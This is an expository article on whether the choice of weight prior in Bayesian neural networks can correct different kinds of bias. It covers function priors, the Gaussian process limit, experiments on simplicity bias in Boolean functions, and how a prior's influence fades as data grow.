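# Can weight priors correct bias in Bayesian neural networks? Prior choice and the large-data limit

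## Bayesian neural networks, weight priors and the kinds of bias

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The user chooses a prior distribution before seeing any data, and training updates it to a posterior distribution. The network makes predictions by averaging over the posterior, which also gives a measure of each prediction's uncertainty. David MacKay and Radford Neal popularised the approach in the 1990s. Since the user has to choose a prior anyway, one might hope to find one that compensates for a fault in the data or the model and makes the predictions more accurate. Whether this is possible depends on the fault, and the word "bias" covers several kinds.

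### From a network to a posterior

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers. Each layer takes a vector h from the layer before and returns φ(Wh + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of additive constants and φ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of b are also called "biases", but they are ordinary parameters unrelated to error, and we count them among the weights from here on. If we put all the entries of every W and b in one long vector w, the network is a function f(x; w) from inputs to outputs. Ordinary training searches for a single good w by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training data.

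Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, a review that *Statistical Science* published in 2026, set out the Bayesian alternative. It needs two ingredients. The prior p(w) is a probability distribution over weight vectors, fixed before the data D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)} come in. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed outputs if w were the right weights. In regression the usual likelihood takes each yᵢ to be f(xᵢ; w) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ²; in classification the network's outputs pass through a softmax, a function that turns them into class probabilities. Bayes' rule combines the two:

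p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

The left-hand side is the posterior. The denominator p(D), called the evidence or marginal likelihood, does not depend on w and only makes the total probability equal one. Comparing two weight settings therefore requires only the product of likelihood and prior for each.

Few users care about the weights themselves. For a new input x′ they want the posterior predictive, the prediction that results from averaging over the posterior:

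p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice, one samples several weight vectors from the posterior, runs the network with each and averages the results. The sampled networks' predictions are similar where the data constrain the function closely and vary more elsewhere. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that interval, the model's predictions are wrong and its reported uncertainty grows.

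### The MAP estimate and weight decay

A cheaper course is to look for the single weight vector with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. Give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², take the regression likelihood above, and write out the negative logarithm of the posterior:

−log p(w | D) = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))² + (1/2τ²) ‖w‖² + constant

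Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Multiplying through by 2σ² does not move the minimum, so the MAP estimate minimises the squared error plus a penalty of (σ²/τ²)‖w‖². In plain gradient descent, this penalty multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one at each step, which is why engineers call it weight decay. A narrower prior gives stronger decay. Anyone who trains a network with weight decay is implicitly using a Gaussian weight prior.

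A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, while a flat prior adds no penalty and leaves maximum likelihood. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper on approximately Bayesian ensembles, writes the Gaussian prior with a separate variance for each weight, so that different layers can have different amounts of weight decay.

The MAP estimate uses the prior but doesn't average over the posterior, so its predictions can differ considerably from those of the posterior predictive. Suppose the posterior for a cat-or-dog classifier falls into three clumps. The first holds 40% of the probability and contains the highest peak, and its networks give a certain photograph a 95% chance of showing a cat. The other two clumps hold 30% of the probability each, and their networks put the chance at 30% and 20%. The MAP prediction is 95%, while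 the posterior predictive is 0.4 × 95% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.3 × 20% = 53%, which is close to even odds.

The prior also acts differently in the two procedures, so experience with weight decay is a poor guide to what the same Gaussian does to a full posterior. A zero-mean Gaussian has its highest density at zero, so the MAP penalty always favours smaller weights. But in many dimensions there is hardly any volume near zero, and almost all of the Gaussian's probability lies in a thin shell at a distance of about τ√d, where d is the number of weights. With a million weights and τ = 0.1, a weight vector drawn from the prior has length 100, give or take about 0.07. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, warns that this shell rarely reflects useful knowledge and "can severely bias the inference".

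### Four errors that share a name

Prior-induced bias is the error that arises because the prior pulls the posterior away from the truth. Suppose a network has one weight, f(x; w) = wx, with a true value of w = 3 and a prior centred on zero. Let σ = τ = 1, and let the squared training inputs sum to 4. The posterior mean is then Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + 1), which averages 12/5 = 2.4 over the noise, so the prior moves the average estimate a fifth of the way from 3 to zero. A better prior corrects this error by definition, since the prior caused it. Widening the prior to τ = 10 raises the average estimate to 2.99. Collecting a hundred times as much data does the same, because in a simple model like this one the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

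Data bias is a systematic gap between what the training data show and the ground-truth function, the input-output relation one wants the network to learn. Suppose the instrument that recorded the outputs reads 10% too high. The data now point to 3.3 instead of 3, and adding more data only narrows the posterior around 3.3. In this toy case, a prior centred on 1.8 with variance 1 corrects the bias, bringing the average estimate to exactly 3. But there would be no reason to choose 1.8 without knowing about the faulty instrument, and the cancellation holds for only one amount of data. With a hundred times as much data, the average estimate is back at 3.30. Someone who knows about the fault would do better to include it in the likelihood, by specifying that the recorded outputs are too high.

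Inductive bias is a learner's preference among functions that fit the training data equally well, and it need not be an error at all. Arbel and colleagues point out that no learner can do without it, since a finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many general rules. They mention image classifiers that tell cats from dogs by the background. If every cat in the training set sits on a sofa and every dog stands on grass, "look at the animal" and "look at the furniture" fit the photographs equally well, and only the learner's own preference decides between them. A prior has real purchase here. For two weight settings w₁ and w₂, Bayes' rule gives

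p(w₁ | D) / p(w₂ | D) = [p(D | w₁) / p(D | w₂)] × [p(w₁) / p(w₂)]

When the two fit the data equally well, the first bracket equals one and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Another thousand images of cats on sofas would not change these odds; that would take some images of dogs on sofas. It is hard to find a prior over weights that favors classifying by the animal rather than by the furniture.

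Inductive bias comes from other parts of the design as well as the prior. Arbel and colleagues trace it to the architecture, the training algorithm and any manipulation of the training data. A convolutional network, for instance, slides the same small filter over the entire image, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Such networks do well on fairly small data sets. Transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions, outperform them on some tasks when the data set is very large, such as a collection of 300 million labelled images.

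A model is misspecified when no setting of its weights gives the distribution that produced the data. An example is a straight line fitted to outputs that follow y = x², with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The line with the lowest mean squared error is flat at 1/3 and misses by 2/3 at both ends. A prior over slope and intercept can only change which line is fitted, which might reduce the error in one place but increase it elsewhere. Correcting the misspecification requires a richer model, because a prior can only distribute probability among functions the model already contains.

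So changing the prior can in principle remove error that the prior introduced, and it can shape inductive bias. It can correct data bias only with outside knowledge of what is wrong with the data, and it cannot make the model represent a function that it otherwise couldn't.

### Computing the posterior

For a real network, the integral in Bayes' rule has one dimension per weight, often millions in total, and no closed form. Every experiment on priors therefore relies on some approximation.

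Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the negative log posterior as a landscape. It gives a point in weight space a random push, follows its motion using gradients from the full data set, and takes the places where it stops as samples from the posterior. HMC comes closest to the exact answer, but running it on modern architectures has taken large numbers of specialised processors. Stochastic-gradient sampling computes each gradient on a small batch of data and adds noise, so that the weights move around the posterior instead of settling at one point. It needs much less computation than HMC but can have trouble crossing between separate regions of good weights. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, most often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts it to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, from the posterior. The independence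 assumption ignores correlations between weights, and the fitted distribution tends to cover a single region. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the MAP estimate and sets its width from the curvature of the log posterior there. It adds little computation to ordinary training but also describes only one region. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, typically five, that start from different random weights. Fortuin presents this as a rough approximation to the posterior predictive, and in practice it usually beats more carefully crafted Bayesian methods.

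The methods that need less computation may not behave like Bayesian inference. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* tested variational inference, the Laplace approximation and stochastic-gradient sampling, among others, on synthetic regression and real image classification. The methods did not update consistently, and when data arrived in stages they failed to retain information from the earlier data. An experiment that swaps one prior for another under such a method therefore tests the prior and the approximation together, and either could cause a null result.

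### How the isotropic Gaussian became the default

Most Bayesian neural networks use an isotropic Gaussian prior, in which the weights are uncorrelated and all have mean zero and the same variance, fixed in advance. According to *TensorBNN* (2020), a paper on a later software package, Neal's original software also gave each weight a zero-mean Gaussian prior but placed a further prior on the precision, the inverse of the variance, so the data influenced the variance.

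Its appeal is mostly convenience. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, recommends it as "a good default prior" for its mathematical properties and its simple logarithm, which is the quadratic penalty of weight decay. Sampling from it is trivial. In variational inference the divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula. It also resembles the way engineers already start training, with random weights from zero-mean Gaussians, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook, simply adopts that starting distribution as the prior. (The textbook version divides the variance by the number of units feeding each layer, so it is not strictly isotropic.)

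None of this amounts to a belief about the problem at hand, and Arbel and colleagues find no theoretical evidence that the Gaussian is preferable to other choices. But hardly anyone knows what to use instead, because a single weight among millions has no meaning to form a belief about. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "convenience priors" for this reason, and *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the difficulty to heavy overparameterisation, which obscures how the weights relate to the data.

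Some also argued that the choice of prior hardly matters, because the architecture should encode the modeller's assumptions. Fortuin writes that early studies on small networks and simple problems seemed to support this, since they found no conclusive evidence against the Gaussian. Opinion has since shifted. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) still describes the isotropic Gaussian as the standard choice, but denies that it is neutral.

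*Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) examined the weights of networks after ordinary, non-Bayesian training. In fully connected networks the weights had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, and in convolutional networks neighbouring weights within a filter were strongly correlated. Priors with these features improved performance on several image classification data sets. That improvement is better evidence for the priors than the trained weights are. The weights are not conclusive evidence because stochastic gradient descent seems to produce heavy tails itself, so the pattern may reflect the optimiser as much as the task. These priors also still describe weights, and Arbel and colleagues argue that the prior over functions, which a weight prior sets only indirectly, matters most to practitioners.

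## How a prior over weights becomes a prior over functions

A weight prior makes no predictions until an architecture turns each weight vector into a function. The function prior P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights expresses the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[weights w express f] p(w) dw

The indicator 1[·] equals one when the statement inside is true and zero otherwise, so the integral is the total prior probability of the weight vectors that give f. With finitely many inputs and outputs, one can estimate P(f) by drawing many weight vectors from the prior and calculating the fraction that give f. In regression, a single function usually has probability zero, so the function prior is described as a distribution over the outputs at any chosen set of inputs.

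Changing the architecture changes the function prior even if the weight prior stays the same. In the model f(x; w) = wx, with a standard Gaussian prior on w, the slope falls within 0.1 of zero with probability 8%. If we add a second weight with the same prior, so that f(x; w) = w₂w₁x, the probability rises to 22%, because a product can be small when only one of its factors is. The second model therefore favours nearly flat lines more than the first, even if the modeller did not intend it to.

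### Density over weights and density over functions

MAP training looks for the most probable weight vector, although what the user wants is presumably the most probable function. Wolpert, in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* (1993), showed that these can differ considerably. Suppose that there are as many weights as there are output values to specify, and that each function has the same number k of equivalent weight vectors. (There is always more than one, since swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged.) The usual rule for changing variables in a probability density then gives

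p(f | D) = k p(w | D) / J(w), where J(w) = |det ∂fᵢ/∂wⱼ|

Here fᵢ runs over the network's outputs at all possible inputs. The Jacobian J(w) measures how much a small region of weight space expands when the network maps it to functions. Where J is small, many weights give nearly the same function, so the density over functions is high there. To find the most probable function, training should therefore minimise −log p(w | D) + log J(w) instead of the first term alone.

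One of Wolpert's examples reduces to a single weight with output tanh(w), which lies between −1 and 1. The prior is proportional to exp(−0.2w²), and there are no data. The most probable weight is zero, which gives an output of zero. But J(w) = 1/cosh²(w), so the corrected objective is 0.2w² − 2 log cosh(w), which has minima near w = ±5, where the output is ±0.9999. The density over outputs is about 37 times higher there than at zero, because tanh maps a wide range of large weights to a very narrow range of outputs near 1 or −1.

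In larger networks the correction favours weights that can change a lot without affecting the function. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value, and J is zero. The same can happen when hidden units duplicate one another or the network ignores an input. Wolpert took this as a theoretical argument for pruning units and sharing weights.

The posterior predictive needs no correction. It averages f(x; w) over p(w | D), so each function counts in proportion to the total probability of the weights that express it. The prior density at any one weight vector therefore matters little for a full Bayesian network. A function whose weights all have low density can still have a large total probability if they fill a big enough region of weight space. Dividing the weight prior by J(w) would make MAP training find the most probable function under the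 original prior, but it would also change the posterior average.

### The Gaussian process limit

For very wide networks the function prior has a simple form. Take one hidden layer of N units, and draw all weights independently from zero-mean Gaussians, with variance σᵥ²/N for the output weights and σ_b² for the output's additive constant. The output is a sum of N independent random terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as N grows, and so does the joint distribution of the outputs at any finite set of inputs. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Its mean here is zero, and its covariance function, or kernel, is

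K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σᵥ² E[h(x) h(x′)]

where h(x) is the activity of one hidden unit with random incoming weights. The kernel says how similar the outputs at two inputs are likely to be before training. Radford Neal proved this result for one hidden layer. According to Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, the extension to deep networks followed two decades later.

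In the infinite-width limit, as long as the output weights are independent with finite variance, only the variance of their distribution matters, by the central limit theorem. The variances, the activation function and the depth affect the prior over functions only through the kernel of the resulting Gaussian process. How fast this process learns depends on how well its kernel suits the target.

The limit also removes some of what makes neural networks useful. Apollonio and colleagues note that with independent Gaussian weights, the hidden layers no longer represent features of the data, and a network's outputs become independent of each other. They also object to the assumption of independent Gaussian weights because trained weights show dependencies and heavy tails. They study an alternative in which all the weights leaving a hidden unit share a random variance. The wide limit is then a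 mixture of Gaussian processes, and the outputs stay dependent. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, warn against treating the limit as a replacement for a finite network, because the limit's kernel is fixed, whereas training a network is in many ways like learning a kernel.

### Measuring the function prior on Boolean functions

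A kernel doesn't directly show which functions are likely. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) measures this on a problem small enough that the possible functions can be counted. Each function takes seven binary inputs and returns 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ functions. The network is fully connected, with 10 layers, hidden layers 40 units wide and tanh activations, and it can express all of these functions.

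They drew the weights from a zero-mean Gaussian and estimated each prior from 10⁸ draws. They varied the Gaussian's standard deviation σ_w from 1 to 8 to change the function prior without changing the architecture. In a deep tanh network, large weights produce what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which two similar inputs become less alike with each layer, so the output depends erratically on the input.

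They measured how simple a function is with an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute that length in general, but a compression method due to Lempel and Ziv can approximate it by counting the distinct patterns in the string, so that a constant string scores low and a random one high. We write K for this score.

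At σ_w = 1 the prior strongly favoured simple functions, with probabilities falling roughly as P(f) ∝ 2^(−K). This bias weakened as σ_w increased. The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, stopping when every training label was right, and tested them on the other 64. Such a training set is fitted perfectly by 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ functions, and choosing one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The network with σ_w = 1 generalised much better than the one with σ_w = 8 on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. Over 1,000 random starts, the σ_w = 1 network most often reached a function simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network typically reached more complex ones.

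The difference persisted with more data. In a test with 100 labelled inputs out of 128, the researchers examined 10,000 solutions. None from the σ_w = 1 network had a complexity much above 70, and none from the σ_w = 8 network had a complexity much below 70. Both sets of solutions fitted the same kind of training data perfectly, so in this test the width of a Gaussian weight prior determined what the network learned.

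These networks were trained by a variant of stochastic gradient descent, not sampled from a posterior, so the evidence about Bayesian networks is indirect. Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict the complexities of the functions the networks would learn. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For the best few functions at each complexity, they multiplied this likelihood by the measured prior. The predictions closely matched the trained networks' results across targets and training set sizes. In a similar setup, a direct Gaussian process calculation also matched the trained networks.

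### Why favouring simple functions is not enough

Mingard and colleagues estimate that, at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable under the prior than the average function. This bias was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

The number of bit strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose that the prior probability of each function is proportional to 2^(−aK). The total probability of all functions with complexity K is then proportional to

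2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1 − a)K)

If a = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets the same total probability. The prior measured at σ_w = 1 was nearly flat across complexity levels. If a < 1, complex functions together get most of the probability, however improbable each one is.

If a = 0.8, a single simple function with K = 20 is 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times more probable than a single complex function with K = 120. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many complex functions, so their total probability is 2²⁰ (about a million) times that of the simple ones.

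Data can overcome this, but the weaker the bias, the more data it takes. Suppose the target is one of the functions with K = 20. Each training label rules out about half of the complex functions and never rules out the target. With a = 1, the complex functions start out 2²⁰ times more probable than the target, and about 20 labels bring the odds to even. With a = 0.8 it takes 40 labels. With a = 0, which makes all functions equally probable, it takes 120 of the 128. (In practice it takes more in each case, because complex functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs survive much longer.)

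One can also put the measured figure into a standard bound from learning theory, which Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the same study, give in an approximate form. If a learned function f has prior probability P(f) and fits m random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

1 − (δ P(f))^(1/m)

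A function 10²⁵ times more probable than average has P(f) ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. With 64 examples and 95% confidence, the bound on its error is 41%, compared with 50% for guessing. This bound applies to the simplest functions, which the σ_w = 8 network seldom finds. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), reports that the function priors of ordinary networks follow Zipf's law, meaning that a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. On the Boolean problem, this would give the top-ranked function a probability of about 1.1% and lower the bound to 11%. Actual errors may be much lower than these bounds, but when there are 10³⁸ functions, being 10²⁵ times more probable than average guarantees little about a function's error.

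A simplicity bias can also be too strong. Mingard proves that a Zipfian prior is necessary for efficient learning: priors that fall off more slowly leave too much probability on complex functions, while those that fall off faster underfit many targets. Mingard and colleagues could not make the simplicity bias of their networks significantly stronger, so they did not test the effect of a stronger bias.

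### How far the weight variance reaches

The variance had this effect in deep tanh networks. With ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero and are far more common in practice, the function prior hardly changed with σ_w and resembled that of the tanh network at σ_w = 1. This is because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without additive constants by a positive number only rescales the output, so a classifier that looks at whether the output is positive gives the same answers. Wilson and Izmailov point out that when each layer of a ReLU network has its own variance, the variances can combine so that they affect only the scale of the output. The scale matters in regression, or when a softmax turns outputs into probabilities, but it does not change which class scores highest.

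Mingard and colleagues repeated the tanh experiment on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They trained fully connected networks with hidden layers 200 units wide on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until the networks classified every training image correctly. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth, both of which push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. When they replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more simplicity-biased networks shrank, as it had on complex Boolean targets. These problems are too large for the likelihood to be calculated, so the Bayesian explanation is an extrapolation here. The networks were also much weaker than the convolutional ones normally used for images.

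### Gelada and Buckman's objection

Before the Boolean study, researchers had argued about whether Gaussian weight priors give a sensible function prior. Carles Gelada had asserted on Twitter that Bayesian neural networks make no sense, and he and Buckman then explained why in a blog post. Their argument starts from the fact that a large network can fit almost any labels, including wrong ones. If a network is trained to fit a correctly labelled training set D plus some wrongly labelled examples, the resulting function, f_bad, agrees with the ground-truth function f* on D but is wrong elsewhere. Both functions fit D perfectly, so their posterior odds given D equal their prior odds. If the prior gives the two about the same probability, so does the posterior. Gelada and Buckman call such a prior "generalization-agnostic". Under it, no amount of training data reduces the uncertainty about an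 input outside the training set.

This follows from Bayes' rule, and it means that an "uninformative" prior over functions is not a safe default, because it prevents learning. The argument counts against actual Bayesian networks only if Gaussian weight priors are agnostic in this sense. Gelada and Buckman give two reasons to suspect that they are. A Gaussian gives nearby weight vectors similar densities, and training usually moves the weights only slightly from their starting point, whether the labels are right or wrong. Good and bad solutions should therefore lie close together and have similar prior probability. They suggest that Bayesian networks may work in practice because approximate inference doesn't find anything close to the true posterior, though they describe this part of the post as "pure speculation".

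Wolpert's correction illustrates why the reasoning fails at the step from weights to functions. Two weight vectors can have the same prior density while the functions they express have very different prior probabilities, because one function may correspond to a much larger region of weight space.

In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2020) agrees that a vague prior placed directly on functions "would be disastrous", since it would amount to white noise. But a vague prior over the weights of a convolutional network does not produce a vague prior over functions, because the architecture supplies structure. Wilson and Izmailov develop this reply by separating a model's support, the range of data sets it could produce, from its inductive biases, the relative probabilities it gives those data sets. A model's ability to fit wrong labels shows that its support is wide, but not how probable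 those labels are under the prior.

They support this with several experiments. A Gaussian process with a standard smooth kernel fitted CIFAR-10 images with random labels perfectly, and scored 10.4% on test images, about the same as random guessing. With the true labels, the same model reached 54.3%. So a model with a well-understood preference for smooth functions can also memorise noise. They then estimated the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels under the prior, while corrupting more and more labels. The marginal likelihood fell steadily, both for a Gaussian process and for a convolutional network with a Gaussian weight prior. An agnostic prior would have shown no such decline. However, the estimates are approximate, and the network's estimate relies on the Laplace approximation.

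Wilson and Izmailov also drew random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and compared its outputs on pairs of MNIST digits. At every prior variance they tried, outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, since two images of the same digit tend to share pixels, and almost any smooth function would give them similar outputs. They also cite a more telling result from Zhang and colleagues, who found that passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network before applying a simple kernel classifier raised test accuracy from 54% to 71%. Penalising large weights added only two more percentage points, so most of the useful prior knowledge seems to have come from the architecture.

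### What the Boolean results say about the dispute

The Boolean experiments measure the quantity in dispute, and the results contradict Gelada and Buckman's suspicion about ordinary networks. With ReLU activations, or tanh at σ_w = 1, independent Gaussian weights produce a prior whose probabilities for different functions vary over many orders of magnitude, and which favours functions that generalise on simple targets. The Bayesian calculation itself predicts good generalisation, so it also seems unnecessary to suppose that poor inference makes up for a useless posterior.

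But the case they feared does occur in tanh networks. The preprint proves that as width, depth and σ_w all go to infinity, the outputs at different inputs become independent, so every function on m inputs has probability exactly 2^(−m) in the limit. For any training labels, half of the functions that fit them output 1 at a new input and half output 0, so the network learns nothing about that input. Wilson and Izmailov's claim that a "relatively wide range" of weight distributions gives a reasonable function prior fits the ReLU results, but in deep tanh networks that range does not extend to arbitrarily large σ_w.

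The network at σ_w = 8 is also a problem for Gelada and Buckman's criterion. They ask that a prior give higher probability to functions that generalise well than to those that don't. For simple targets, this prior does so by an enormous factor, yet the network still generalises poorly. Comparing individual functions is the wrong test because there are so many bad ones that their combined probability matters. Wilson's note has a better criterion, that the total mass of good solutions should exceed that of bad ones.

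### No free lunch

A preference for simple functions helps only if the target is simple. The no-free-lunch theorems for supervised learning make this precise, and the proof is easy for the Boolean problem. Once the 64 training inputs and their labels are fixed, the targets that agree with those labels include every possible labelling of the other 64 inputs exactly once. Whatever a learner predicts for a new input, half of those targets agree with it. Averaged over all 2¹²⁸ targets, every learner therefore has a test error of exactly 50%, whatever its prior.

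A network that does better than chance on simple targets must then do worse than chance on others. This loss can be hard to notice because it can be spread over a huge number of complex functions. Under ideal compression, about half of all functions have the maximum complexity, so a tiny disadvantage on each of them offsets a large advantage on the few simple ones. In the preprint's experiments, however, networks could score worse than chance on the parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones in the input is odd.

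A function with a short description can also be rare under random weights. With five inputs, the function that returns 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal has the output string 1001 repeated eight times. It did not appear once in 10⁸ random draws of the weights. The functions that random weights often produce therefore overlap only partly with those we would call simple.

The theorem assumes that all targets are equally likely, which hardly anyone believes about a real problem. Mingard and colleagues point out that even a modest upper limit on the target's complexity rules out most functions and makes learning possible. The default Gaussian prior on a ReLU network encodes a belief of this kind, whether or not the user intended it. If the target is more like parity, changing the variance of that Gaussian will not help much, and the user would need a different architecture or a prior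 designed in function space.

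## Why the prior normally fades as data grow

The Boolean networks learned from at most 100 examples, few enough that the width of a Gaussian prior determined what they learned. Statisticians usually expect a prior to matter less as data accumulate, and in the simplest models they can calculate how much less.

### One unknown mean

Suppose that n measurements of an unknown quantity θ carry independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², and that the prior on θ is Gaussian with mean m and variance τ². If ȳ is the average of the measurements, the posterior is Gaussian with mean

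(1 − B)ȳ + Bm, where B = σ²/(σ² + nτ²)

and variance Bτ². The factor B is the weight that the prior mean receives. For σ = τ = 1 it is 9% at n = 10, 1% at n = 100 and 0.1% at n = 1,000. In effect, the prior adds σ²/τ² imaginary measurements that all came out at m. That is one measurement when σ = τ = 1, but a hundred when τ = 0.1, and then the prior still has a weight of 9% after 1,000 real measurements.

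Castillo (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*, a set of lecture notes, splits the error of such a posterior mean into two parts. If the true value is θ₀, they are

squared bias = B²(m − θ₀)² ≈ σ⁴(m − θ₀)²/(τ⁴n²)

variance = (1 − B)²σ²/n ≈ σ²/n

The squared bias falls as 1/n² and the variance only as 1/n, so noise in the data soon contributes more error than the prior does. With a prior centred on 0, σ = τ = 1 and a true value of 3, the squared bias is 0.074 and the variance 0.083 at n = 10. At n = 1,000 they are 0.000009 and 0.001, so the bias from a prior centred three standard deviations from the truth accounts for less than 1% of the expected squared error.

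The benefit of a helpful prior fades in the same way. If the true value is 1 instead of 3, the same prior reduces the expected squared error from 1/n, the error of the plain average, to 1/(n + 1), an improvement of 9% at n = 10 and 0.1% at n = 1,000. (In general, the prior helps if (m − θ₀)² is less than 2τ² + σ²/n.) In this model, a well-chosen prior noticeably improves the estimate only when data are scarce.

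### The likelihood grows and the prior does not

Much the same happens in more complicated models, because the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per observation, whereas the log prior is a single term. For the true parameter value θ₀ and some other value θ₁, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(θ₁ | D)/p(θ₀ | D)] = Σᵢ log [p(yᵢ | θ₁)/p(yᵢ | θ₀)] + log [p(θ₁)/p(θ₀)]

By the law of large numbers, the sum of the n log-likelihood ratios is close to −nK, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution at θ₁ from the true one. For two Gaussians with unit variance and means a distance d apart, K = d²/2. If the prior density is a million times higher at θ₁ than at θ₀, the prior adds log 10⁶ ≈ 13.8 to the log odds for θ₁. Cancelling this takes about 28 observations when d = 1 and about 2,800 when d = 0.1. But if θ₀ and θ₁ give the same distribution, K is zero and the data never change the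 prior odds.

Weight decay can hide this effect. Engineers usually minimise the average error per example plus λ‖w‖², and matching this to the MAP formula gives λ = σ²/(nτ²). Keeping λ fixed as the data set grows therefore narrows the prior, with τ² shrinking as 1/n. In the one-mean example with m = 0, the estimate is then ȳ/(1 + λ) at every n, so its bias does not fade.

### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

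In 1774 Laplace showed that, under a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, the posterior approaches a Gaussian as the number of tosses grows. Sergei Bernstein and Richard von Mises gave more explicit versions in the early twentieth century, and the general theorem is named after them.

The theorem uses the Fisher information matrix I(θ), which measures how much one observation reveals about each direction in parameter space. It is the average of s sᵀ, where s is the gradient of log p(y | θ) with respect to θ. In the one-mean example, it is 1/σ².

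Castillo states the theorem for n independent observations from a model with a fixed number of parameters, one value of which, θ₀, is the true one. It has four main conditions. Near θ₀ the log-likelihood must be smooth enough to have a quadratic approximation. The matrix I(θ₀) must be invertible. There must be statistical tests that can tell θ₀ from all values more than a given distance away, with error probabilities that go to zero. And the prior must have a density that is continuous and positive at θ₀. Then

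sup_A | P(θ ∈ A | D) − N(θ̂, I(θ₀)⁻¹/n)(A) | → 0

in probability as n grows. Here A ranges over all sets of parameter values, N(·,·)(A) is the probability that a Gaussian with the given mean and covariance assigns to A, and θ̂ is an efficient estimate such as the maximum likelihood estimate. The prior does not appear in this limit. Two people who start from different priors, both of which meet the condition, therefore end up with nearly the same posterior. A further consequence is that an interval with 95% posterior probability contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments.

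The proof combines three facts. The tests exclude parameter values far from θ₀, so nearly all the posterior probability lies near θ₀. In that region, the quadratic approximation makes the likelihood a Gaussian bump whose width shrinks as 1/√n. A continuous prior is almost constant across a narrow enough bump, so normalising the posterior cancels it. With a standard Gaussian prior, unit noise and a true value of 3, the posterior at n = 100 lies roughly between 2.8 and 3.2, and the prior density falls by 70% over that interval. At n = 10,000 the posterior lies roughly between 2.98 and 3.02, and the prior density falls by only 11%.

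The review *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) says that the prior's influence disappears "to first order" as data grow. In a smooth model, the prior still shifts the posterior mean by about I(θ₀)⁻¹∇log p(θ₀)/n, but this shift shrinks as 1/n, faster than the width of the posterior.

The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be. In a simulation in *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013), the Gaussian limit became a good approximation at several hundred to several thousand observations, but the model was smooth and had few parameters. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) shows that the smoothness condition is unnecessary if the log-likelihood is a concave function of the parameters and the prior is log-concave. A Gaussian prior is log-concave, but the log-likelihood of a neural network with hidden layers is not concave in its weights.

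### Consistency

Consistency is a weaker property. It means that the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of the truth goes to one as data grow. The posterior does not have to become Gaussian or converge at any particular speed.

Consistency is impossible if the prior gives zero probability to a region around the truth. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior probability of that region stays zero however much data arrive. Suppose a modeller uses a uniform prior between 0 and 2 for a slope whose true value is 3. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates just below 2, and its width does not reveal the error. Gaussian priors avoid this problem because their density is positive everywhere.

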